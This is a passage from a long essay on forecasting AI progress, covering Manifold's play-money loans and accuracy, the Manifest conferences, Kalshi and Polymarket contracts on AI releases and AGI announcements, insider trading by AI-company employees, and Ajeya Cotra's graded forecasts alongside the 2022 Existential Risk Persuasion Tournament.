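According to *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025), another user had noticed that prices rarely get close to 100% even when an outcome is certain. He learned that locked-up mana was the reason by borrowing a great deal of mana from other users and from Manifold. He then lost it betting on Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the Canadian Conservatives. He tried to clear the debt by getting the Canadian question resolved wrongly and repaying his lenders at once, but the transfers did not stand and he ended up 5 million mana in debt.

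### Lending the mana back

Manifold lends traders part of what they have bet. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* analyzes a scheme in which a trader gets back 1% of the mana still locked in each bet every day, interest-free, and repays it when the question resolves. The trader has 63% of the stake back after 100 days and 97% after a year.

The post argues that the loans hardly help. Its example is a fair coin toss that takes a week to resolve. A trader who stakes 100 mana, and values mana tomorrow at 1% less than mana today, sees the bet as a loss of 6.8 mana without the loan and 6.6 with it. The arithmetic is right, but a loan of 1% a day returns little in a week. On a ten-year question, a trader who wants a 5% annual return would see the same bet as a loss of about 39 mana without the loans and only about 1 mana with them. Interest-free loans would therefore fix most of the problem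 if traders could borrow as much as they liked.

Under Manifold's current rules, a user without a subscription can owe at most as much as their holdings are worth after subtracting loans, and no more than 5% of that sum in any one market. Someone who has reached the limit gets no mana back from a new ten-year bet until it resolves. Traders complained about this in January 2026 in comments on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026). One saw a return of more than 5% on a three-year question but had no mana left to buy it. Another thought the overall limit would push people toward short questions, and a third wrote, "I guess I'll just stop trading long-term." Subscribers can borrow more, but at 0.03% a day, or about 11.6% a year, so they would lose money by borrowing to hold a bet that earns 2%.

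That month Manifold also tried paying 5% annual interest on open bets. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* considers this the better remedy, and Kalshi and Polymarket already pay interest in cash. Manifold soon stopped, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest.

*Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026) praises Manifold's loans for making long-running forecasts practical. It has a point, but Manifold withdrew the loans in 2024, brought them back, and then changed the terms again. A trader deciding whether to lock up mana until 2036 has to guess what the loan rules will be for most of that time and whether the site will survive. Some users doubt that it will because, they say, it has never broken even.

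### Play money and accuracy

Alexander once doubted that play money could work at all, but by the time he wrote *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022), the experience of Metaculus and Manifold had softened his view. Manifold argues that traders care about prestige and about watching their balance grow, and that play money has already produced good forecasts in sports betting and in markets inside companies such as Google. Some users do seem to care. In the January thread, one wrote that he treated his balance as a record of how well he predicted, and another wrote that buying mana would feel like cheating.

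Sports are an easy case, however, because a season produces hundreds of results within months, so traders quickly find out who forecasts well. A question about AGI by 2036 resolves only once, after most of today's traders have probably left.

*Manifold Markets isn't very good* cites two comparisons unfavorable to Manifold. In a forecasting contest run by Alexander's blog, Manifold did worse than a simple average of forecasts from as many people as had traded in each market. The post also compares Brier scores, which average the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Manifold reported a score of 0.168 and Metaculus 0.111.

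The gap in scores is large, but the sites' questions were not all the same, and a site with easier questions will score better. The contest is stronger evidence because everyone forecast the same events. Neither comparison measures what cash would add, since people on Metaculus don't bet at all. Measuring that would require a play-money market and a cash market with identical terms, so the two Olympiad markets, whose terms differed, can't be used.

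Play money has a clearer weakness on questions about human extinction, where anyone who buys a "yes" share is giving mana away. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* reports that a few very rich traders buy these shares anyway and hold the price wherever they want it, to draw attention to the danger.

A trader can use a limit order to hold up a market's price with relatively little mana, and the price then mostly reflects that trader's view. Suppose a believer offers to buy 100,000 "yes" shares at 0.20 mana each, which costs 20,000 mana. To push the price below 20%, skeptics must first buy the matching "no" shares at 0.80 each, for 80,000 mana. That is the combined starting balance of 80 new users, and they would have to wait decades to earn a 25% return.

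A billionaire could cause the same problem in a cash market, but 20,000 mana costs about $200, and some users have built up more than that from years of daily bonuses and small wins.

### Who bets on AI, and which way they lean

In the 2025 letter, Manifold told investors that a "significant fraction" of its active users came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of finance firms. It gave no number, and it had a reason to overstate the share, because it was about to start selling access to these users through a job board and forecasting tournaments sponsored by employers. It also wanted to become the leading place to forecast AI, and planned to look for new users in technology and finance instead of "casting a wider net that could dilute our user base."

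That may be a sensible way to run a business, but it makes the site a worse check on Bay Area opinion. Hanson wanted prices that doubters would have to bet against or let stand. A skeptical economist in Ohio who has never heard of Manifold feels no pressure to bet against its price on AGI. If skeptics like him stay away, the engineers are mostly betting against one another. They can still correct a colleague whose forecast is more extreme than the rest, but will have trouble correcting an error they all share.

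It is hard to tell from the prices whether Manifold's users share a bias about AI. Manifold publishes a record of how often events happened at each price, but it covers the whole site, so results from elections and sports could hide a bias in the AI questions. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* found a bias toward "yes" across the site, with events happening less often than the prices implied. Most AI questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date, so if the same bias affects them, Manifold's prices make AI seem closer than it is.

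Manifold's results on individual questions are mixed. Traders put Olympiad gold slightly below even odds just before AI won it, and they gave some chance to a 2025 milestone on Marcus's list that AI then missed. Neither price was unreasonable, and detecting a systematic bias would take a few dozen questions like these. The site allows people to bet against their own side. One LessWrong skeptic bet that AI would win Olympiad gold and made a profit worth about a dollar.

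### Four years of Manifest

Manifold held the first Manifest on 22–24 September 2023 at a former hotel in Berkeley, the Rose Garden Inn, now called Lighthaven. The venue belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. The announcement, *Forecasting Festival hosted by Manifold*, advertised a talk with Hanson, a panel with Kalshi and Polymarket, a workshop on writing good forecasting questions, and a murder mystery with its own prediction market. It also listed finding jobs and hiring people as reasons to attend. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, was among the guests.

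Kevin Roose covered the event for the New York Times. He came because a Manifold founder invited him, according to *Prediction markets covered in the NYT podcast Hard Fork*. His podcast had discussed a popular Manifold market on LK-99, a material wrongly claimed to conduct electricity without resistance at room temperature. Roose found about 250 technology workers, bloggers, economists and students, and described the mood as "equal parts Math Olympiad and Burning Man," as excerpted in *NYT on the Manifest forecasting conference*. Alexander adds in *Mantic Monday 10/30/23* (2023) that federal regulators refused to let Kalshi offer markets on elections on the day of the conference.

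The 2024 event ran from 7 to 9 June, and the organizers hoped for 500 to 700 people. Manifold's *Manifest Schedule* lists a session by James Grugett, another Manifold founder, on the most valuable uses of prediction markets over the next five years and how AI would fit in. In the same hour, guests could discuss anthropics, or philosophical reasoning from one's own existence. The listing specified "the kind of reasoning, not the company," presumably because many people at Lighthaven would have thought of Anthropic first.

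By Manifest 2025, held on 6–8 June 2025, the AI companies were well represented. The event's website, Manifold and Manifund's *Manifest 2025*, lists a well-known OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, and Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It gave good odds that Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Noam Brown of OpenAI would attend. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic took part in a session on how AI is changing hiring in technology. Polymarket was the main sponsor, and Kalshi and the newsletter company Substack sponsored the event at the next level down.

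The organizers expected 500 to 650 people at Manifest on 12–14 June 2026. They planned to open the venue, Lighthaven, to the public on the first evening for a free career fair with sponsors who were hiring. LessOnline, a festival for rationalist writers, was due to take place there the weekend before, with a "summer camp" on the days between. People who bought tickets for all three could spend ten days there.

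### The dispute over guests in 2024

A week after the 2024 event, the Guardian published Jason Wilson and Ali Winston's report on Lighthaven. Quillette's *Enemies of Free Thought* (2024) summarizes the charges in order to reject them. The reporters alleged that Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had funded Lightcone with stolen money, and that Lightcone had used it to buy Lighthaven and had hosted events there that gave a platform to racists and eugenicists. FTX's bankruptcy estate wanted about $5 million back.

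Quillette called the Guardian's reporting shabby and described a program with a mathematics lecture, a lively debate about AI safety and a market where people traded rare objects. Others in these circles also found basic errors in the report, including about who paid for a building, and spent most of their replies on them. But correcting those errors doesn't answer the complaint about whom the organizers invited.

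Some effective altruists had made that complaint before the Guardian did. Ahead of the event, they objected to guests whose public reputation they considered pro-eugenics. An organizer replied that a conference benefits from accomplished people outside its field. *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, a firsthand account of one attendee's impressions, calls the Guardian article flawed but describes a group of guests who were curious about "scientific racism." They would mention an interest in "demographics," for example, to find out whether a stranger was "one of us."

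The organizers don't seem to have changed their approach much. The 2025 website listed Richard Hanania, a writer critics had objected to by name the year before, among the likely attendees.

The dispute matters for forecasting because some people stayed away. The post that criticized Manifold's accuracy argues that such guests drive off the people they insult, leaving the community with fewer points of view. A commenter replied that the post gave plenty of figures about accuracy but none for this claim. That's true, and the forecasts of people who didn't come would be hard to measure. But the argument doesn't depend on one's opinion of the guests. Like the worry about the site's narrow user base, it rests on the fact that a market can't use the knowledge of people who refuse to join it.

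### What people go to Manifest for

Manifold's *Manifest 2026* (2026) describes the event as "ostensibly about prediction markets, but secretly about connecting with old friends" and with people one admires from obscure corners of the internet. It quotes a past guest who thought "Substack and Twitter live" was a more accurate description. Of the eight talks from 2025 that it advertises, three were about betting or trading, and none, judging by the titles, was about when advanced AI will arrive.

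Most of the markets attached to the event are about the guests. In 2025 the website said that its notable speakers had promised to come and invited people to "bet on whether they will!" The writer Michael Lewis and a co-founder of Kalshi did not attend, and their markets fell to zero. The markets are a shared joke, but they can also help someone deciding whether to buy a ticket judge which speakers are likely to come.

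The best-known market of 2023 was less useful, because the traders and their friends could arrange the outcome they were forecasting. Roose's report, reproduced in *NYT on the Manifest forecasting conference*, opens with this market, which put the chance of an orgy at the event at 28% when he arrived. The figure rose to 47% the next day and to 100% on the third, because there had been one.

Manifold distinguishes personal markets from forecasting when it ranks traders. Under its *Guidance for running a market*, questions that only the author or close friends could settle, such as whether the author will go on a date, normally don't count toward a trader's ranking. Questions about Manifold's own rankings don't count either.

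That record is the best argument for taking the site seriously as a check on forecasters. Others can see what a trader on Manifold has won and lost, whereas confident talk about AI over dinner leaves no such record. This is close to the public score that Hanson wanted in 1990. The planned job board could give mana some real value, since a trader with a good record might get hired for it. But some of the most likely employers are AI companies, and a trader who hopes to work at one has a reason to be careful about how she bets publicly on its prospects.

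Manifest attracts people who like to argue. The organizers say they want guests to meet thinkers they "vehemently agree/disagree with," and one of the 2025 talks was about whether trading and gambling had gone too far in America. Hanson came in 2025, as did the economist Noah Smith, whose pair of inflation bets did not show what he believed. Scott Sumner, who had asked what the point of Yudkowsky's loan was, was likely to attend.

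On AI the disagreement was narrower. The 2025 website named roughly 50people, including Alexander, who had just won his bet on image generators, and Gwern, who confirmed the win and was listed as likely to come. It didn't name Marcus, Caplan, Litt or deBoer. Several hundred others attended, some of them no doubt skeptical, and a famous skeptic may have declined an invitation. Still, an engineer looking for someone at Lighthaven to bet against her timeline would have met many more of her colleagues than people who had publicly bet against them.

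## Real-money markets on AI and the employees who know the answers

Kalshi and Polymarket pay out in real money, so they could attract the outsiders that Manifold lacks, such as skeptics who have little reason to trade for play money. Kalshi is an American exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency for futures trading. Polymarket records its trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can read, and sends Americans to a separate site.

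Outsiders have joined prediction markets, but mostly to bet on sports. PYMNTS's *Kalshi Becomes $40 Billion Company With New Funding Round* (2026) reports that Kalshi's customers were trading at an annual rate of more than $1 trillion by October. Sports bets and combination bets made up about 85% of its volume in the 30 days to 20 November, according to UA.News' *Объем институциональных торгов на платформе Kalshi вырос на 4 124%*, citing Fortune. Kalshi's question about when OpenAI will achieve AGI had drawn about $810,000 in total by June, according to Solflare's *Big Tech & Business*. Institutions alone traded more than 30,000 times that much on the exchange in October.

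### Bets on releases, rankings and valuations

Most of the money bet on AI goes into questions that resolve within weeks or months. The technology news site The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million.

A market on a model's release has to define what counts as a release. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket's trades, reproduces the terms of a contract on whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by 30 September 2026. An open waiting list counted as a release, but a closed trial didn't. The model had to be called GPT-6, or people had to recognize it as GPT-5's successor in the way that GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3.

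Kalshi's terms depended more on the model's name. One contract was on whether OpenAI would release its next model, Astra, before October, and another was on "a model called GPT-6 or greater." On 2 September, the first traded at 98 to 99 cents and the second at 87 to 89 (Hari, 2026, *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*). Traders were almost sure the model was coming, but saw about a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI would call it something else. The next day, OpenAI launched it as GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who had seen the launch page a day early could have bought the second contract for 88 cents and expected to collect a dollar.

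Other contracts are bets on whose model will be "best" at the end of a month, as ranked by a leaderboard. In June 2026, a Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic would be on top at the end of the month stood at 85%, with $1.82 million traded. Less popular versions have almost no trading. Orrery's *Will Google have the best AI Agent* shows a contract that would be settled by Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In July its price was 4 cents, with only $107 traded in a day and a gap of 5.9 cents between the buying and selling prices.

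A ranking shows which company is ahead but not how much progress any of them has made. If every company started improving its models twice as fast, the order could stay the same, leaving the prices of leaderboard contracts unchanged.

Traders also bet on what the companies are worth. On 4 November 2026, traders in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* put the chance that Anthropic would go public at between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion at 65.5%, with about $319,000 traded across all the price ranges. A "yes" on that range cost 68.3 cents and a "no" cost 37.3, so buying both would have cost $1.056 for a guaranteed payout of $1. As with share prices, nobody could infer an AI timeline from these odds.

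### An AGI contract with no definition of AGI

Polymarket also has a contract that pays if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces by 31 December 2026 that it has created AGI. The rules, which Struct reproduces, make official information from OpenAI the main source but also allow "a consensus of credible reporting." Kalshi's rules are shorter. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the outcome depends on whether OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI by the deadline, and the rules state "Outcome verified from OpenAI."

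Neither exchange defines AGI in these rules. An announcement is enough, even if no independent expert believes it. The contracts would pay nothing if OpenAI built AGI without announcing it, or if another company built it first. The second possibility is serious because traders in two Manifold markets had made Google DeepMind the favorite, according to The Information.

Two people with opposite views of AI could therefore agree on the price. One trader might see a 20% chance that OpenAI builds AGI by the deadline, a 50% chance that it would announce AGI if it had built it, and a 2.5% chance that it would announce AGI if it hadn't. She should pay up to 12 cents (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.12). Another might think AGI is impossible this decade but see a 12% chance that OpenAI will claim it for publicity. He should also pay up to 12 cents.

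That was the actual price on Polymarket on 3 June 2026, according to ClearMarket (2026), a site that republishes data from both exchanges. ClearMarket names UMA, a cryptocurrency project, as the system that decides the outcome. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it in time. If a dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote on it, and some of them may have bet on the question. They could have to decide whether a joke by OpenAI's chief executive was an announcement, or whether a researcher on a podcast was an official representative. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Alexander had the impression that the exchanges had handled disputed outcomes as well as possible.

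In late 2025, prices on the two exchanges implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026, and six months later they had hardly moved. If traders had thought an announcement equally likely in every month, a price of 13% at the start of the year should have fallen to about 8% by June, because less of the year remained. Either traders had come to expect an announcement sooner, or few of them were paying attention.

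The market is small enough that inattention is plausible. Struct counted 504 traders and $78,000 in trades, an average of about $23 a trade. A skeptic who put the chance at 4% could buy "no" for 88 cents and expect a return of about 9%. But the market had only about $9,000 available to trade against. If she invested $5,000 at that price, she would expect to make about $450, which wouldn't pay a professional for a day's research. The Dartmouth economist Eric Zitzewitz, whom UA.News cites, has also said that small traders tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes. If they did so here, the 12% price was too high.

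Kalshi offers later deadlines, so its prices together look more like a timeline. In April 2026 they were 15% for OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. By June the last figure was 46%. In late 2025, Manifold's traders had given even odds that anyone would build AGI before 2036. These prices fit together poorly, because they give one company a 46% chance by the end of 2029 and the whole world only a 50% chance six years later. One explanation is that Kalshi's traders expect OpenAI to announce AGI before most people would agree that it exists. The Manifold price was also several months older, and locked-up mana tends to pull such prices toward 50%.

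### What Astra's launch did to the bet

Within days of Astra's launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were coming, so Huang was also praising his own company's product. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reports that Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI. OpenAI had not confirmed that it was, according to WBHP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026).

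Huang doesn't represent OpenAI, so his statement couldn't settle either contract. The clause about credible reporting doesn't change this, because it requires reporters to agree that OpenAI had made the announcement, and they agreed only that Huang had. The question was still open on 7 September, when Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) promised odds on what OpenAI would announce before 2027.

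The launch gave traders reasons to move the price in both directions. A stronger model makes a claim of AGI more believable, but a launch is also the obvious occasion to make one, and OpenAI didn't. Suppose a trader had put the chance of an announcement in 2026 at 12%, and had assigned half of that chance to the Astra launch. After the launch passed without an announcement, she should have cut her estimate to about 6% (0.06 / 0.94), however impressed she was by the model. Such a fall would not mean that AGI had become less likely.

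OpenAI, whose statements decide Kalshi's AGI contract, is also a business partner of the exchange. In July 2026, ChatGPT began displaying Kalshi's odds on World Cup matches, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*. The deal had nothing to do with AGI, and nobody has shown that it affects how Kalshi settles bets.

### The employees who bet

Someone who writes a company's announcements knows the answers to many of these questions in advance. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for betting on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, told staff that the employee had used confidential company information. OpenAI hasn't published the employee's name or trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

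Others may have done the same. The analytics firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions on events at OpenAI, held in 60 wallets, the pseudonymous accounts Polymarket's users trade from. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), 13 new wallets bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. Another new wallet made more than $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return after OpenAI's board removed him in November 2023.

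The browser bets are hard to explain innocently, because so many new accounts made the same large bet at the same moment. The Altman bet is weaker evidence, because newspapers were reporting almost hourly on the talks about his return and an outsider could have made a good guess. Anyone who searches thousands of wallets for well-timed wins will also find some that were only luck.

In the largest case, US authorities charged a Google employee with insider trading in June 2026 after he won more than $1 million on Polymarket, allegedly using company data (Hively, 2026, *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*). His winnings exceeded the total traded on the two exchanges' OpenAI AGI questions by that month. The data apparently concerned what people search for, so even this case may have had little to do with AI.

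### What the companies, exchanges and regulator forbid

OpenAI says its policies prohibit employees from using confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets." Other companies had also been scrambling to stop such bets, according to The Information. OpenAI's wording doesn't ban betting itself, so an engineer who finds the public evidence convincing could in principle bet on AGI by 2030, but she would have trouble proving that nothing she saw at work had influenced her. Careful employees will therefore stay out of these markets, so the markets can't test the beliefs of the people suspected of absorbing short timelines from their colleagues.

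The exchanges have been less consistent. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that both courted people with inside information because their bets would provide a "signal." Yet in February 2026 Kalshi punished a video editor employed by the YouTube star MrBeast for trading about $4,000 on his videos with "near-perfect" success. Roberts (2026) reported in *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading* that the fine was about $20,000. The employer then fired the editor, according to Pollard (2026). Kalshi also reported suspicious trading to the CFTC.

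American commodity law is more permissive than the law on shares. An oil company may trade on what it knows about its own plans, since hedging would otherwise be impossible. But a 2011 CFTC rule forbids trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its owner. An OpenAI employee who bets on a secret launch date would probably break that rule. It is less clear that OpenAI would break it by betting on its own launch.

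The agency has meanwhile fought to keep control of the exchanges. In October 2026 it proposed to define sports contracts as swaps, a kind of financial contract that it regulates, and sued Utah to stop the state from acting against platforms such as Kalshi. Neither step concerns employees who bet on their employers. Roberts (2026), in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*, wrote in April that insider trading had reached unprecedented levels within a year but might soon end.

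### Who pays for an accurate price

Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that letting insiders trade is "bad for traders, but good for information-seekers." If a release contract stands at 60 cents and an employee who knows the launch is tomorrow buys until it reaches 95, everyone who looks at the price gets a more accurate estimate of the chance of release. Hanson wanted markets to reward people for knowing things, and an employee who has read the launch plan knows more than anyone guessing from rumors.

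However, an insider can buy only if somebody sells to her. Suppose a contract has an even chance of paying a dollar, one trader in ten knows the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the answer is yes, the ten insiders in every 100 traders and half of the other 90 will want to buy, which makes 55 buyers. If it is no, only 45 will want to buy. A dealer who receives a buy order should therefore put the chance of a yes at 55%, and must charge 55 cents to break even. For the same reason, the dealer can pay sellers only 45 cents.

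Each outsider now loses an average of 5 cents a trade to the insiders. If half of the traders are insiders, the dealer has to charge 75 cents and pay 25, so an outsider loses 25 cents. Outsiders who notice this will leave, which raises the insiders' share and widens the gap between the dealer's prices again. Eventually the insiders have nobody left to trade with, and the price is no longer informative.

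Both sides are right, because a single informed trade improves the price that day, but the expectation of many such trades can drive other traders away. Sports bettors and gamblers who enjoy the game may put up with some losses, so busy markets can survive a few insiders, but a market with 504 traders is more vulnerable.

Alexander's argument also leaves out the employer's interests. OpenAI pays its staff to keep launches secret, and a price jump caused by their bets can reveal the date to a competitor. Worse, an employee with a large bet against a September release has a reason to delay it, for example by finding one more bug in August.

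The public gains little from a bet on a secret that is about to come out anyway. The 13 wallets that bet before the browser launch may have made Polymarket's price more accurate for a few hours, but hardly anyone outside the market could have used the better price in that time. The wallets' winnings came from traders who guessed wrong.

### What a release date says about 2030

An employee learns very little about AI timelines from knowing next month's release date. Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030. She puts the chance that OpenAI releases a new model this September at 90% if AGI will arrive by 2030 and 80% if it won't, since companies release models in either case. If she learns for certain that the release is coming, her estimate for AGI by 2030 should rise only to about 33%. Learning that the model will be called GPT-6 shouldn't change it at all.

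In July 2025, some people at OpenAI knew a few days before the public did that their model had probably reached a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano had said that such a result would shorten his timeline. An insider who traded on this knowledge would have revealed the news a few days early.

Inside knowledge of this kind seldom reaches more than a few months ahead, because nobody at an AI company has seen the models of 2030. On the long questions, employees have better evidence than outsiders about the latest systems, but they also share colleagues and a financial stake in the company, which may bias their forecasts in the same direction. A few people at OpenAI could know how the AGI contracts will resolve, but only because they would know whether the company was about to say it had achieved AGI, which is also short-range knowledge.

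## Forecasts scored in public without money

People who can't or won't bet on AI can still publish forecasts and grade them later. They don't need an opponent or have to tie up money, and they can answer a dozen questions in an afternoon. But they usually choose the questions and grade the answers themselves, and they risk only their reputations if they are wrong. Comparing their records with those of bettors gives some idea of what money adds.

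### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. In December 2024 she answered a survey about where AI would stand a year later, and in January 2026 she graded her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had guessed too high on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered.

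Her worst error was on the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which she expected to grow from an annual rate of about $4.5 billion to $17 billion. It reached $30.5 billion. Part of the error may have come from the survey's starting figure, which a friend told her should have been closer to $6.4 billion. The same growth from that figure would have given a forecast of about $24 billion, still a fifth too low. She noted that her errors were the opposite of the conventional view that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

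Cotra forecast METR's "time horizon" for 2026. This is the length of software task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record in January was 4 hours 49 minutes, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised that to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and put the chance of less than 15 hours at about one in five.

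In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Going from under 5 hours to 24 takes about 2.3 doublings, and 1.3 of them had happened with ten months left. In early March, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since METR's margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But of the 19 tasks in the test that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time.

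Perhaps nobody will ever score either number. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that by July the best models had reached the top of METR's scale, and METR hadn't managed to design tasks long enough that the models would fail. Like Barnett in 2023, Cotra conceded because of what she expected to happen next. She did so within two months, with no money at stake.

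She may also have underestimated revenue again. Her median forecast for December 2026 was annualized revenue of $110 billion for the three companies, and she gave a one-in-five chance of more than $300 billion. In July, Wiblin thought OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track to pass $200 billion by the end of the year.

### Ten tasks, graded in August

Cotra also chose five pairs of tasks in January. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier task in each pair by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. On Planned Obsolescence (2026), she graded all ten as of 13 August:

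| Field | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
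| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Disputed |

The Olympiad and wedding questions had the clearest results. In 2025 every model had failed on the hardest Olympiad problem, and a year later several AI systems got a perfect score. Cotra concluded that AI still couldn't plan a wedding, because anyone who could sell an AI wedding planner would already be doing so, and she would have heard about the first such wedding and might well have attended it.

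Two AI models, Sol and Fable, did much of the grading. Fable was more lenient, guessing that an AI had already organized a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it. It also counted the video as done at first. When Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

Readers corrected her, as Alexander's readers had corrected him. When she announced on X that AI had beaten her mathematics forecast, several people replied that AI couldn't yet explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself. She then called the forecast ambiguous but "beaten in spirit." Litt conceded his bet the same month, even though AI could prove the theorem but still couldn't write the paper by itself.

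Between January and August, the standard for *Slay the Spire 2* changed from the win rate of a top player to that of a top player with 50 hours of practice. Nobody seems to have mentioned this. The change made no difference, because the best-documented AI player won six games out of ten on the easiest setting and none of 21 on a harder one. But an opponent with $500 at stake would probably have caught it, because someone with money at stake reads the terms more carefully than a forecaster rereading her own blog.

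Cotra had the impression that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her percentages can't confirm this, because she gave the chance that AI would do each task by 31 December but no expected dates. If AI finishes the video by then, the mathematics paper counts, and nothing else changes, AI will have done four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, which is exactly the expected result if each easier task had an 80% chance and each harder one a 20% chance.

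She also noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI tends to be better at such tasks. Most bets on AI also favor such tasks, because bettors need conditions they can check. Partly for this reason, she didn't automatically raise her estimates for more extreme outcomes. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research during 2026. Other forecasters, including some who usually expect faster progress than she does, told her this seemed a bit high. By March it felt about right to her again.

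### The 2022 tournament

Cotra's forecasts come from one person who follows AI for a living. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, offers a larger sample. Some of its 169 participants were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages that rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the rewards included cash prizes, so participants could earn money for accuracy without staking any of their own.

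By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, as the institute reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
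| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On Olympiad gold, the experts were about as wrong as Christiano, and the superforecasters were much further off.

Under Christiano's scoring rule, an onlooker who had trusted both groups equally and treated the four results as independent would now trust the experts about 65 times as much as the other group. But the results aren't independent, and if she counted them as one surprise, she would trust the experts two to four times as much.

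Over the full set of questions, though, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure and 60 times the true one.

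In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The AI experts may have understood AI better, or they may have been optimistic about their own subject, as specialists often are, and lucky that AI progressed quickly. A skeptic of Bay Area timelines would suspect optimism and luck, and four results from one field can't rule that out.

Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or extend the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no sign that it beat trend extrapolation. Barnett had also learned from his $1,000 bet that trend extrapolation is hard to beat.

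The most important finding for AI timelines is that participants' accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100. The most accurate forecasters in this tournament disagreed about the distant future as much as everyone else, so onlookers can't settle on a long-term view by adopting the views of those who were right about 2025.

More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

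### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Tournament participants had four months and a financial reason to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much. The institute had already tried to find out why in a smaller study in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in effective altruism had suggested the worried participants.

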